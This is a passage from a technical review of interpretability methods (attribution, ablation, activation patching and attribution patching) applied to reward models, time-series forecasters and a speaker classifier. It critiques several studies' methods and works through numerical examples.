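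The last MLP did so in at least 192 of 200 pairs for each type in the table below. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it were nearly as frequent. In ArmoRM, the frequent components were more scattered. On safety pairs, its second most frequent component was the MLP in layer 12, with 139 appearances.

Nadaf concludes from attribution that the reward signal is in the last three MLPs, but these counts alone don't establish that. A component that adds a long vector will tend to have a large dot product with any direction, and Lieberum and colleagues note that in Chinchilla the final layers dominate the length of the final state. A simple control would be to replace w with random vectors of the same length. If the last MLP still reached the top ten almost every time, its rank would reflect the size of the vector it adds to the residual stream rather than any information about quality.

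The same control would help with a second result. Nadaf compared the ten most frequent components across types of pair using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components two lists share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Skywork's values ran from 0.82 to 1.00, so any two lists shared at least nine of their ten components. ArmoRM's ran from 0.43 to 0.67, or six to eight shared components. Nadaf interprets this as Skywork having one general circuit and ArmoRM having several specialised ones. But if the same few layers add the longest vectors on every text, Skywork's lists would overlap whatever circuits it used.

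To test whether attribution predicts causal importance, Nadaf then patched all 64 attention blocks and MLPs. Each patch replaced a component's activations in the run on the better answer with its activations from the worse one. The last column gives Spearman's ρ between the absolute contributions and the absolute patching effects.

| Model | Type of pair | Last MLP in top ten, of 200 pairs | ρ with patching, one pair |
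|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Helpfulness | 199 | −0.445 |
| Skywork | Correctness | 199 | −0.255 |
| Skywork | Safety | 198 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | Helpfulness | 196 | −0.282 |
| ArmoRM | Correctness | 192 | +0.125 |
| ArmoRM | Safety | 193 | +0.075 |

The averages are −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs contributed the most, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 units of reward. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). The late MLPs had almost no patching effect.

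Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, the first in its category, and Nadaf describes the values as point estimates. The reason is probably computing time. Attribution takes about 10 seconds per pair, but patching takes 30 minutes, so patching all 695 pairs would occupy one processor for two weeks per model. Three of the p-values are below 0.05, but they apply to the 64 components on one pair and can't be used to predict the result on another. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the Pearson correlation was +0.42 and the Spearman correlation was +0.125, so a few extreme components can change the measured correlation.

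### Does redundancy explain the disagreement?

Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy in the residual stream. When a patch disables a late MLP, parallel paths compensate, but nothing downstream can make up for a damaged early layer. Nadaf also thinks the gap is wider than in language models, perhaps because a model that outputs a single number has more ways to compensate.

Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it. Its direct and total effects must therefore be equal, apart from the change in the normalisation's divisor. If its contribution differs by 5.60 between the two answers, moving its last-token output from one run to the other should change the reward by about 5.60. An effect near zero suggests a problem with the comparison.

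The paper's appendix describes a likely cause. The two answers usually differ in length, and the software copies activations position by position from the start, stopping at the end of the shorter text. If the better answer has 300 tokens and the worse one has 200, the patch never reaches token 300, the only one the head uses. Earlier tokens can affect token 300 only through attention in a later layer, and no attention follows the last MLP, so the measured effect of that MLP is exactly zero, however much it contributes. If the better answer is the shorter one, its last token receives a vector from the middle of the other text. Nadaf doesn't give the lengths of the pairs, so it isn't certain that this happened, but it would produce the pattern in the results.

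Patching may overstate the effect of early layers. Attribution covers only the last token, while a patch replaces a component's output at every shared position. Because the two answers consist of different words, patching the first MLP attaches information about one answer's words to the words of the other. This patch has an effect of 30.31, but completely replacing the better answer with the worse one would lower the reward by an average of only 6.4 on Skywork's helpfulness pairs. Much of the patch's effect could therefore be the model's reaction to a garbled text.

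Nadaf ran no language model for comparison, so the claim that scalar outputs widen the gap between attribution and ablation is untested. Published results suggest that much of the pattern isn't specific to reward models. McGrath and colleagues compared attribution with ablation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, measuring both at the last token of 1,209 prompts about facts. Early layers in that model also had large total effects and almost no direct effect. But the two measures did correlate in the late layers, where few components remain to respond to an ablation, whereas Nadaf finds one of the starkest mismatches there.

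The claim is also open to doubt in principle, because attribution in a language model usually targets one logit or one logit difference, such as (u_Mary − u_John)·h_final. This target depends on a single direction in h_final, so the other d − 1 dimensions don't affect it, just as with a scalar head. Any additional redundancy in reward models would have to come from their training, not from the size of the output.

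A fairer test would use pairs of equal length, patch only the last token, and first check that the two methods agree on the last MLP. Running the same procedure on the language model Skywork was built from would provide the missing control. Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and confirm causal claims by patching holds whatever these tests show, because direct and total effects are different quantities.

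### Heads with several objectives

ArmoRM has no fixed readout direction. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, gave it 19 linear heads, each of which scores one objective r_i, such as helpfulness or verbosity. A small gating network reads the state at the end of the prompt and assigns each objective a weight g_i. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Most of the objectives favoured long answers, so the model also subtracts a multiple λ_i of the verbosity score from each:

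R = g_1·(r_1 − λ_1·r_verbosity) + … + g_19·(r_19 − λ_19·r_verbosity)

The plain average of the 19 directions, which Nadaf uses instead, can be badly wrong for a particular prompt. The model card for RLHFlow's *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1* includes an example in which the user asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The largest final coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, although the request doesn't involve code, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. A plain average gives every objective a coefficient of 1/19, or 0.053. If a component raises the verbosity score by 1, it therefore appears to raise the reward by 0.053 under the plain average, but it actually lowers the model's reward by 0.109.

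Nadaf's patching effects use the same average. The near-zero correlation for ArmoRM therefore compares two measurements of a score that the model doesn't output.

An exact direction is available, because the gate depends only on the prompt. Once the prompt is fixed, all the g_i are constants, and collecting terms gives

w(prompt) = g_1·w_1 + … + g_19·w_19 − (g_1·λ_1 + … + g_19·λ_19)·w_verbosity

Both answers in a pair have the same prompt, so they have the same readout direction. RLHFlow's example code computes the 19 final coefficients, and multiplying each by its objective direction and summing the results gives that direction, w(prompt). Attribution then works as it does for Skywork, except that the readout direction changes with the prompt.

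This treats the gate as fixed, like the divisor, so it ignores how components affect the gate's weights while the model reads the prompt. Swapping activations between two answers to the same prompt doesn't change the gate, because each token's state depends only on the tokens up to that point. Zeroing a component throughout the text can change the gate, so part of the measured effect may come from weighting the objectives differently.

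## Removing components

Unlike direct attribution, ablation includes how the rest of the network responds to a missing component, because the later layers run on the altered state.

### What to put in a component's place

The three replacements introduced earlier are zero ablation, which inserts zeros; mean ablation, which inserts the component's average vector; and resample ablation, which inserts the component's vector from another input, picked at random. Li and Janson (2024) group these three in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* because the inserted vector carries no information about the current input. They add a fourth, optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant vector that changes the model's output least.

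Replacing a component's output with zeros, an average or a copied vector doesn't require a vocabulary, because the replacement happens before the output head runs. It can be done in any transformer. For example, Nadaf's library offers zero ablation for reward models and reports the change in reward.

Mean ablation needs some care with time series. Li and Janson compute a separate average for each token position. In a forecaster, position 24 might be noon in one series and midnight in another, so averaging by position would blend the two. Averaging by hour of the day instead could give a different result.

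### How large an effect has to be

Suppose a language model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" by 1.5 logits, with no other token close. If removing a component shrinks this gap by less than 1.5, the answer stays the same, so a researcher who counts changed answers will record no effect for many components. But removing almost any component from a model that forecasts temperature will change the forecast, even if only from 15 degrees to 15.02. The exceptions are components whose output the head ignores and no later component uses.

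A study of a numeric model needs a threshold for which ablation effects are worth explaining, and one way to set it is to measure noise. If the model samples its forecasts, the noise level is the difference between two runs with different random seeds. If the model is deterministic, a researcher can add random errors to the input and record how far the forecast moves. For a temperature forecast, these errors should be the size of the thermometer's. If the forecast typically moves by 0.1 degrees, an ablation effect of 0.02 degrees isn't worth explaining.

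The threshold can also be based on how much error a user would tolerate. Bao and colleagues let the head removals in each layer raise the error by up to 1%. In a model with 20 layers, rises of 1% per layer would compound to 22%.

A large rise in loss after removing a component may only reflect general damage to the model. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) zero-ablated 476 components of a language model applied to time series, and measured the loss on periodic series and on control data. Removing one head in layer 20 raised the loss by 3.40 on periodic series and by 0.13 on control data. Removing one in layer 13 raised it by 3.35 and 2.56, respectively. The two heads look about equally important when only the periodic loss is measured, but only the one in layer 20 is specific to periodic series.

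### The average as the best constant guess

Suppose component A of the temperature forecaster contributes 1, 5 and 9 degrees on three days. Its average contribution is 5. Leaving aside any response from later components, the forecast shifts as follows:

| Day | A's contribution | Shift under zero ablation | Shift under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | +4 |
| 2 | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | −9 | −4 |
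| Mean squared shift | | 35.67 | 10.67 |

On the second day, A contributes 5 degrees of a 15-degree forecast, but mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. Replacing A's output with its average changes nothing because the output was already at its average that day. Measuring a component's importance with mean ablation therefore requires many inputs.

The mean squared shift of 10.67 is the variance of A's contribution. For any constant a that replaces a contribution c,

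average of (c − a)² = variance of c + (average of c − a)²

The last term is zero when a is the average, so the average gives the smallest mean squared shift of any constant. Zero ablation adds the squared average, 25, to the variance. The difference matters most for a component that contributes 5 degrees every day. Its mean squared shift is 25 under zero ablation and 0 under mean ablation, because the component acts as part of the constant b and explains none of the variation between days.

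Resample ablation gives 21.33 here, exactly twice the variance, because both the original contribution and its replacement vary. Li and Janson use a two-answer example to show how much worse this can be in a language model. If the model is certain of a different answer on each of two inputs, deleting the information that distinguishes them should produce a 50–50 guess, with a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Swapping that information makes the model certain of the wrong answer, so the loss is infinite. With forecasts of 5 and 25 degrees, a constant guess of 15 has a squared error of 100, and a random swap has an error of 0 or 400, averaging 200.

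Under squared error, the average is still the best constant if the output is linear in the component's vector and the coefficients don't depend on that vector. Later layers usually break this condition, which is the reason for using optimal ablation. Li and Janson compared the methods on 156 heads and MLPs of GPT-2 Small, using the Mary-and-John sentences. For the median component, optimal ablation had 33% of mean ablation's effect, 18% of resample ablation's and 11% of zero ablation's. Most of zero ablation's effect therefore came from the zeros themselves, not from the loss of information. To repeat the comparison on a forecaster, one would minimise the squared distance between forecasts instead of the KL divergence.

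### Activations the model never produces

An ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose a component encodes the time of day as a point on a circle, like the tip of the hand on a 24-hour clock. Replacing its output with the average over a whole day gives the centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any time. The later layers never received this vector in training and may respond to it in unexpected ways.

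In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common interventions and found that all of them moved activations outside their normal distribution. Such a change can be harmless, for instance if nothing downstream is affected by it. They call it pernicious when it activates a pathway that is inactive on real inputs.

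The temperature forecaster shows how misleading this can be. Zeroing A's vector (3, 1) leaves the state at (1, 4) after component B. Suppose a later MLP has a unit that fires only when the second entry is more than twice the first, which never happens on real inputs. The unit now fires and adds (2, 0), which the head turns into 4 degrees. After C adds its usual (0, −2), the final state is (3, 2), and the forecast falls from 15 to 14 degrees instead of to 10. A therefore seems to contribute only 1 degree, although it contributes 5.

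Nadaf's library has a distance check based on the work of Grant and colleagues. It estimates the spread of activations on ordinary answer pairs, then computes each altered activation's Mahalanobis distance from them, which is the number of standard deviations from the average, adjusted for correlations. If two entries each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the point (2, 2) is about 2 standard deviations from the average, but (2, −2) is almost 9. The software labels a distant activation harmless if it has little effect on the reward and pernicious if it has a large one.

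The Mahalanobis distance is useful, but the labels "harmless" and "pernicious" are less reliable. Removing an important component should have a large effect, so the label "pernicious" may only show that the component is important. A small effect doesn't prove that the removal is harmless, because Grant and colleagues show that an intervention can leave behaviour unchanged in one context and alter it in another. They also acknowledge that they have no principled way to classify harmful changes for every kind of claim. The average always has a distance of zero, so the centre of the time-of-day circle would pass the check.

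### Self-repair

Later components sometimes compensate for an ablated one, an effect that language-model researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues found that removing one attention layer caused another to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which might encourage backups by randomly disabling parts of a network during training.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures self-repair as the change in the output minus the change in the component's direct contribution. The formula applies unchanged to a numeric output. In the earlier case where B cancels 40% of whatever A contributes, removing A lowers the forecast by 3 degrees but removes a direct contribution of 5, so the self-repair is −3 − (−5) = 2 degrees. This comes entirely from B no longer cancelling part of A's contribution, not from another component taking over A's function.

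*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this kind of opposition accounts for apparent self-repair on the Mary-and-John sentences. It finds that the opposition is already present in the unaltered model, and that all seven reachable heads that fit its proposed law are counterweights. The paper treats zero and mean ablation as different doses of the same intervention, so the amount of apparent repair depends on which one the researcher picks.

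Normalisation can produce self-repair without any component responding, because removing a vector usually lowers the divisor, from S to S′. Adapted to a numeric head, the formula in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* becomes

Δy = (S/S′ − 1)·(y − b) + (S/S′)·Δc

where Δc is the change in the component's direct contribution, measured with the original divisor. Suppose the components together contribute 5 degrees, the one removed contributes 0.1, and S/S′ is 1.02. The forecast then changes by 0.1 − 0.102 = −0.002 degrees, and the component appears to do nothing.

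The paper roughly estimates that normalisation offset about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, in the language models tested. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the normalisation divisor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The paper therefore suggests either avoiding zero ablation or freezing the divisor.

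### Whole layers in five forecasting models

Bao and colleagues (ICML 2026) ran the largest set of ablations on numeric models. In Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.5, Toto and Moirai 1.1, they zero-ablated a layer's attention heads, its MLP or both, and in some runs did this to several neighbouring layers at once. TimesFM has 20 layers and the others have 12, numbered from 0.

The Spearman distances described earlier come from these runs, which used about 2,000 GIFT-Eval contexts sampled so that no single dataset dominated. Chronos was too slow for this benchmark, so it was tested on simulated chaotic systems instead.

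In all five models, removing the first or last layers disturbed the forecasts most, and removing middle layers disturbed them least. In TimesFM, removing every attention head in layer 10 left the forecast error (MASE) about the same on nearly every dataset, while removing the heads in layer 0 raised it by at least 25% on almost all of them.

"Middle" is a loose description. With the MLPs left in place, Chronos-Bolt's most removable attention was in layer 2, near the start. Toto's was in layers 2, 9, 10 and 11 (its last). Bao and colleagues suggest that in some models the late layers matter because of their MLPs, and Toto appears to be one of these models.

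The models also differed in how much they depended on their MLPs. Chronos-Bolt kept its accuracy after losing half of them, while Toto was much more sensitive. One possible reason is that Chronos-Bolt has an encoder that reads the past and a decoder that produces the forecast, while Toto has only one stack of layers. The paper's equations describe the decoder, so the ablations seem to have left the encoder's MLPs intact. Familiar data may also explain the difference, since the only public versions of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt were trained on GIFT-Eval data and the other three models were not.

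Because these are zero ablations, the results for removable layers are more convincing than those for essential ones. If a model still performs well after a replacement as crude as zeroing a layer, it probably doesn't need that layer on those series. But some of the damage from removing TimesFM's first-layer heads may occur because the later layers receive states they never saw in training. Repeating the test with mean or optimal ablation would show how much of the damage has this cause.

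A layer might be removable because it does little or because other layers compensate for it. Bao and colleagues measured the forecasts, not changes in later components, so they can't directly separate these explanations. Their results for Toto provide some indirect evidence. They removed 29% of its heads, about 42 of the 48 in layers 2, 9, 10 and 11, which raised MASE by 3.54%. If each layer's removals alone had raised MASE by the permitted 1%, the four increases would have compounded to 4.1%. If these four layers had been compensating for one another, removing the heads together should have raised MASE much more. Toto's other layers could still have compensated.

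### Layers that resemble one another

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) looked for redundancy before removing any components, by comparing layers with centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA scores how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs, from 0 to 1. The large versions of Chronos, Moirai and MOMENT (which can also fill in missing values) contained blocks of consecutive layers that had high CKA scores with one another.

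This broadly fits the ablation results but doesn't confirm them layer by layer. In Chronos, for example, Wiliński and colleagues studied the encoder, while Bao and colleagues studied the decoder. Similarity between two layers also doesn't guarantee that a numeric head would produce similar outputs from them, because CKA ignores rotation. If a layer rotated every state by 90 degrees, so that (3, 0) became (0, 3), its CKA with the previous layer would be 1. But the temperature forecaster's head, which computes 2x − y + 10 from a state (x, y), would output 16 degrees for (3, 0) and 7 degrees for (0, 3).

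Wiliński and colleagues then removed the interior of each block and kept its first and last layers. Without retraining, removing one block's interior from MOMENT-Large lowered its error in filling in missing values on five of nine datasets, but some other removals made performance considerably worse. After fine-tuning, a MOMENT-Large with all its blocks reduced had forecast errors at most 3.1% higher than the full model's on six datasets, and on one of the six its error was 8.6% lower.

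Fine-tuning a model after removing layers can show that a smaller network can learn the task, but not that the original network made no use of the missing layers. This limitation applies to the most striking results in this area, from *The Few Govern the Many* (Qiu, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that versions of Sundial, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM with an average of 27% of their layers matched or beat the full models in nearly every comparison, but both versions were fine-tuned on the datasets used for testing.

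In *Sustainability of TSFM Deployment and Pretraining*, Luc, Lemonnier and Redko (2026) removed layers from Chronos-2 without fine-tuning and found that much less of the network could be removed without harming performance. They ranked its 12 layers by the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. The last layer scored 0.58 and the other 11 scored between 0.85 and 0.96. Even a layer that scores 0.96 can add a vector at right angles to its input and 29% as long, so the high scores don't establish that most of the network barely changes the state.

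On the six sets of series used to choose how many layers to remove, removing the most redundant layer from Chronos-2 slightly improved its forecasts. Accuracy then declined gradually up to three removed layers and fell sharply at six, which is half the model's layers. With six removed, the model's MASE was about 70% worse than that of repeating the last season's values (a skill score of −69.9%). On the full set of 25 tasks, removing one layer made MASE slightly worse and a quantile-based error slightly better.

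### Redundant models or easy series?

The choice of measure explains only part of the apparent redundancy. Rank distance misses changes in level, so it can overstate how many layers can be removed. But TimesFM's layer 10 also passed the test on MASE, which does respond to such changes.

A small percentage rise in error can be a serious loss if a simple forecast is already good. On the six sets of series above, the full Chronos-2 had an error only 9.57% lower than the rule of repeating the last season. An ablation that raised its error by 10.6% would eliminate that advantage, and one that raised it by 6% would remove more than half. Across all 25 tasks the advantage was 23%, and a 6% rise would remove about a fifth of it. Bao and colleagues found that heavy ablations raised MASE by 3.5% to 10.7%, but they don't express these losses as a share of each model's advantage over a simple rule.

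Easy seasonal series could therefore explain much of the models' tolerance to losing components. Strongly seasonal forecasts kept their seasonal pattern even with 51% of TimesFM's heads removed. The results on chaotic systems are evidence against this explanation, since those systems have no fixed season and Chronos could still forecast them without its middle layers. However, Bao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that copying a similar stretch of the past can forecast chaotic systems surprisingly well, so these systems may not have been a hard test either.

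Qiu and colleagues argue that the redundancy is a property of the models. They trained forecasters of several sizes and found that most layers remained redundant even when the training data covered 41 datasets and 6 billion observations. Their larger models were also no more accurate than the smaller ones. This last result fits the other explanation just as well, because extra layers can't improve the forecasts if a small model already captures what can be predicted.

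The collapse of Chronos-2 shows that redundancy has limits even on ordinary benchmarks. There was also less redundancy in a finer-grained ablation, in which Mishra removed 392 features from Chronos-T5's encoder one at a time and every removal raised CRPS. Sorting the test series by how far the full model beats the seasonal rule would help decide between the explanations. If the middle layers can be removed only where that margin is small, the series are easy, but if they can be removed everywhere, the model has layers it doesn't need.

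## Patching activations between two inputs

An ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Activation patching gives more evidence about the information because it replaces the component's activation with one from a second input that differs from the first in a known way.

The researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied from the clean run. If the output moves towards the clean one, that activation was enough to restore part of the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. The two tests can disagree when two components carry the same information, because restoring either one may repair the output, while corrupting only one may barely change it.

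In text, the two inputs often differ by one word. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), for example, replaces a single noun, verb or adjective.

### Building a pair from numbers

Synthetic series give the most control. A researcher can add up a level, a trend, a daily cycle and noise, then change one of the first three terms and keep the noise to make a second series. The two series have the same length, so their positions line up, unlike those of two answers in preference data.

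Changing one term of a series doesn't always change the network's input. If a forecaster normalises its input, raising the whole series by 5 degrees gives the network the same numbers. The activations are then identical in both runs, so patching between them has no effect, even though the forecasts differ by 5 degrees because the software adds the mean back at the end. Doubling every swing around the mean also leaves the network's input unchanged. Chronos rescales the series without subtracting the mean, so a level shift changes the network's input, but multiplying the whole series by 2 does not.

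Adding a trend has the opposite problem. Suppose the daily cycle swings 4 degrees either side of the mean, which gives a standard deviation of 2.8. A steady rise of 10 degrees over 30 days increases the standard deviation to about 4. After normalisation, the height of the daily cycle falls from 1.4 to 1.0, so the network receives a weaker cycle even though the researcher changed only the trend. The researcher can give both series the same mean, standard deviation and normalised cycle only by changing something else, such as the noise, so it's worth plotting the normalised inputs before patching.

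| How to make the second input | What stays the same | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change one term of a synthetic series | Length, noise and the other terms | The other terms' size after normalisation |
| Shift the level from one hour onwards | The shape on each side | Mean and spread, plus a sudden jump |
| Shuffle blocks of the series | Every value, so also the mean and spread | Trend, cycle, latest values, joins between blocks |
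| Rotate each variable in time | Each variable's values | Its timing relative to the forecast |
| Swap in another real series | Nothing in particular | Potentially everything |
| Edit a robot's written instruction | Camera images and arm position | Sometimes the correct action |

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, studied PatchTST, a forecaster that reads a series in patches of 16 values. They cut each 336-step input into 21 blocks of 16 steps and shuffled them. In an hourly series, a block keeps its place in the daily cycle only if it moves by a multiple of 48 hours, so the shuffle usually breaks the cycle as well as the trend. If patching in an activation repairs the forecast, that activation therefore carries some information about the order of events, but the information could concern the cycle, the trend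 or something else.

For iTransformer, a forecaster that turns each variable's whole history into one token, Kim and Kim also rotated each variable's history by its own random offset of 8 to 88 steps. This destroys the alignment between variables, but they note that it also misaligns each variable with the future values it has to predict. With hourly data, rotating by whole days would at least preserve the time of day.

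A researcher can also change the process that generated the numbers. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies symbolic-regression transformers, which output a formula that fits a set of data points. To study how such a model handles the sine in x₁ + sin(x₂), the paper defines which operators can replace the sine and averages a component's activations over the altered versions.

For some models that output numbers, input pairs already exist or can be made. Reward models are trained on preference pairs, although the two answers in a pair usually differ in many words. For a robot model that takes images and a text instruction, a researcher can change one word of the instruction and keep the images the same.

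*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) warns that replacing a whole residual state may transfer several properties at once, so it is important that the two inputs differ narrowly. If the two series differ only in trend, the copied state can transfer only information about the trend and its consequences, but if they are unrelated, it transfers everything the model has stored at that position.

### Two recordings of the same speaker

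Kalnare (2025), in *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks*, patched activations in a model with numeric inputs and discrete outputs. The model identifies which of nine men is speaking from a short recording of Japanese vowels, given as 12 numbers at each of 25 time steps. It has three layers with eight attention heads each and classified 97.57% of the test recordings correctly.

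Both inputs in a pair are real recordings of the same speaker. The model recognises the speaker with more than 95% confidence in the "clean" recording, but misclassifies the "corrupted" one, giving the right speaker a probability below 50%. Kalnare measures a patch's effect by the change in the right speaker's probability. In the main example, that probability is 10.72% on the corrupted recording. Copying in the output of one first-layer head from the clean recording raises it by 68 percentage points, to about 79%.

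Patching locates a head that can correct the mistake, but doesn't explain why the model made it. Two recordings of one man can differ in speed, pitch, loudness and background noise, and we can't tell from the pair which of these caused the mistake. The time steps may not line up either. The original recordings last from 7 to 29 frames, and the software pads or cuts them to 25, so step 20 could be speech in one recording and padding in the other.

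Kalnare then patched the same head one time step at a time. The 25 effects add up to only about 0.43, and Kalnare attributes the shortfall to nonlinear interactions between time steps. The softmax could produce such a gap without any interaction, because a small rise in log-odds adds little probability when the answer is unlikely. The full patch raises the right answer's log-odds from −2.12 to 1.31, a rise of 3.43. If each time step supplied an equal share of that, 0.137, patching one alone would raise the probability from 0.107 to 0.121, and 25 such increases add up to 0.35.

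Another result does require an interaction between patches. Kalnare ranked patches of single heads at single time steps and applied the best ones together. With five patches, the probability reached 54%, but adding the sixth lowered it to 48%, even though that patch raises the probability when applied alone. Rescaling the output could not reverse the direction of a patch's effect.

### How much of the difference a patch restores

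Researchers usually express the result of a patch as a share of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses this score with the logit difference in models that process images and text, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the same form for language models that count letters. The score works unchanged on a forecast. If the clean forecast is 15 degrees, the corrupted one 11 and the patched one 14, the score is (14 − 11)/(15 − 11) = 0.75. The units and the head's constant b cancel. A score above 1 means that the patch overshot the clean forecast, and a negative score means that it moved the forecast further from the clean one.

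The score becomes unreliable when the two forecasts are close. With a clean forecast of 15 degrees and a corrupted one of 14.9, a disturbance of 0.05 degrees gives a score of 0.5, so the patch appears to restore half the effect. Requiring a gap of at least 1 degree would limit the score from the same disturbance to 0.05. Researchers can apply this filter before patching, because it depends only on the two unpatched runs.

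Language-model studies often keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which can exclude almost every prompt. In *Ablate and Rescue*, only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed, so the paper measured KL divergence instead. With a forecasting model, patching only requires the forecasts for the two inputs to differ enough, even if they are wrong.

Averaging scores over many pairs gives a pair with a tiny gap as much weight as one with a large gap. A better summary, where g is each pair's clean-minus-corrupted gap and p is the change the patch causes, is

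pooled score = Σ g·p / Σ g²

For the two pairs above, the plain average is 0.625 and the pooled score is 0.75. The formula also works when the corrupted forecast is higher than the clean one. If another pair has a clean forecast of 11, a corrupted one of 15 and a patched one of 12, then g is −4 and p is −3, and their product is positive. Averaging p alone would cancel this patch against the first one, although both restore three quarters of the gap.

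The same formula works for a forecast with several outputs if the sums also run over the outputs. Suppose the noon and midnight forecasts are 15 and 8 degrees in the clean run, 11 and 10 in the corrupted run, and 14 and 12 in the patched run. The noon score is 0.75, the midnight score is −1, and the pooled score is 0.4. The pooled score doesn't show that the patch moved the midnight forecast in the wrong direction, so the distance to the clean forecast is also useful. Patching reduces that distance only from 4.5 to 4.1.

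The score can be undefined if it is computed from an error instead of the output. If the actual temperature is 13, the clean forecast of 15 and the corrupted forecast of 11 both have a squared error of 4. The denominator is then zero, although the forecasts are 4 degrees apart.

### Patching a forecaster's attention and MLPs

Kim and Kim measured how much of the rise in mean squared error caused by shuffling they could undo by restoring one component of PatchTST's first layer. They trained a separate model on each of eight datasets and used 100 test windows and three training seeds for each.

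| Dataset | Damage | Recovered by attention | Share of damage | Recovered by MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm1 | 1.129 | 0.229 | 20% | 0.473 |
| ETTm2 | 0.100 | 0.022 | 22% | 0.042 |
| ETTh1 | 0.637 | 0.007 | 1% | 0.202 |
| ETTh2 | 0.089 | 0.000 | 0% | 0.038 |
| Weather | 0.112 | 0.036 | 32% | 0.030 |
| Electricity | 0.691 | 0.058 | 8% | 0.085 |
| Exchange | 0.183 | 0.005 | 3% | 0.075 |
| Traffic | 1.071 | 0.108 | 10% | 0.262 |

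Kim and Kim compared these results with those from linear probes, where first-layer attention had added almost nothing on ETTm2, ETTh1, ETTh2 and Exchange. Attention recovers the least error on those same four datasets, so the two methods seem to agree. But as a share of the error the shuffle caused, attention recovers more on ETTm2 than on ETTm1, Electricity or Traffic. They acknowledge that the agreement holds only in absolute terms. It may partly reflect how much error the shuffle caused on each dataset.

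Patching the MLP recovers more than patching attention on seven of the eight datasets, but this comparison is biased against attention. The MLP takes the attention block's output as input, so the MLP vector stored in the clean run already depends on clean attention, and copying it also restores some of attention's effect. Kim and Kim therefore treat only attention's recovery as informative. The same caution applies whenever a study ranks a component against the ones that feed into it.

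Patching can also make a forecast worse. Restoring the clean output of the third-layer MLP on the Electricity dataset raised the error by 0.020. By that depth, the clean and corrupted streams have had two layers to diverge, so the patch combines a clean vector with a corrupted stream, a pairing that never occurs in a normal run.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs of exact patching with a straight-line approximation. Suppose a component's activation is a, the patch would change it by δ, and M is the measured output. Then

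M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ ∇M · δ

where ∇M, the gradient, gives the rate at which M changes with each entry of a. One backward pass yields the gradients for all components. Together with a forward run on each input, that is enough to estimate every patch. For the last component before a linear head, the estimate of the output change is exact, normalisation aside. Earlier components act through layers that bend the line.

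Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as ½·δᵀHδ plus a smaller remainder, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M. They found that in language models, most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched component rather than from the component itself.

A numeric model scored by its error has a second source of curvature. Let M be the squared error (y − t)², where y is the forecast and t the actual value, and let e = y − t. The gradient is

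∇M = 2e · ∇y

When a patch changes the forecast by Δy, the squared error changes by 2e·Δy + (Δy)², where e is the forecast minus the true value. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which supplies only the first term. If the forecast is exactly right, e is zero, so attribution patching assigns every component a score of zero, even though any patch that changes the forecast would make it worse.

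In the earlier example, removing component B shifted the temperature forecast by +2 degrees, and removing component C shifted it by −2 degrees. The gradient estimates of the change in squared error are −4 for B and +4 for C, while the true changes were 0 and +8. If the original error had been zero, both estimates would be 0 and both true changes would be +4.

Taking the gradient in the corrupted run, where the error is usually larger, avoids a zero gradient, but the estimate is still inaccurate because squared error is curved. If the target and the clean forecast are both 15 degrees and the corrupted forecast is 11, restoring the full 4 degrees lowers the squared error by 16, while the gradient-based estimate is a fall of 32.

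The simplest repair is to estimate Δy from the gradient of the forecast and put that estimate into the exact formula for the error. This takes 64 backward passes for 64 forecast values, or one for a single summary such as the noon-minus-midnight difference.

### Checking and correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang propose a score to flag unreliable estimates, |δᵀHδ| / (2·|estimate|). If the forecast responds linearly and M is squared error, the score is |Δy| / (2·|e|), so estimates become unreliable once a patch moves the forecast by an amount comparable to the original error. Both removals above have a score of 1. In one language model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

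They correct the flagged estimates by adding the second-order term, which takes one more backward pass. This would recover (Δy)² exactly in the linear case. On the Mary-and-John task in Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five small steps cut the average error on the five most important components from 19.78% to 3.54%. A single large step can overshoot. On the same task in Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps lowered it to 18.03%.

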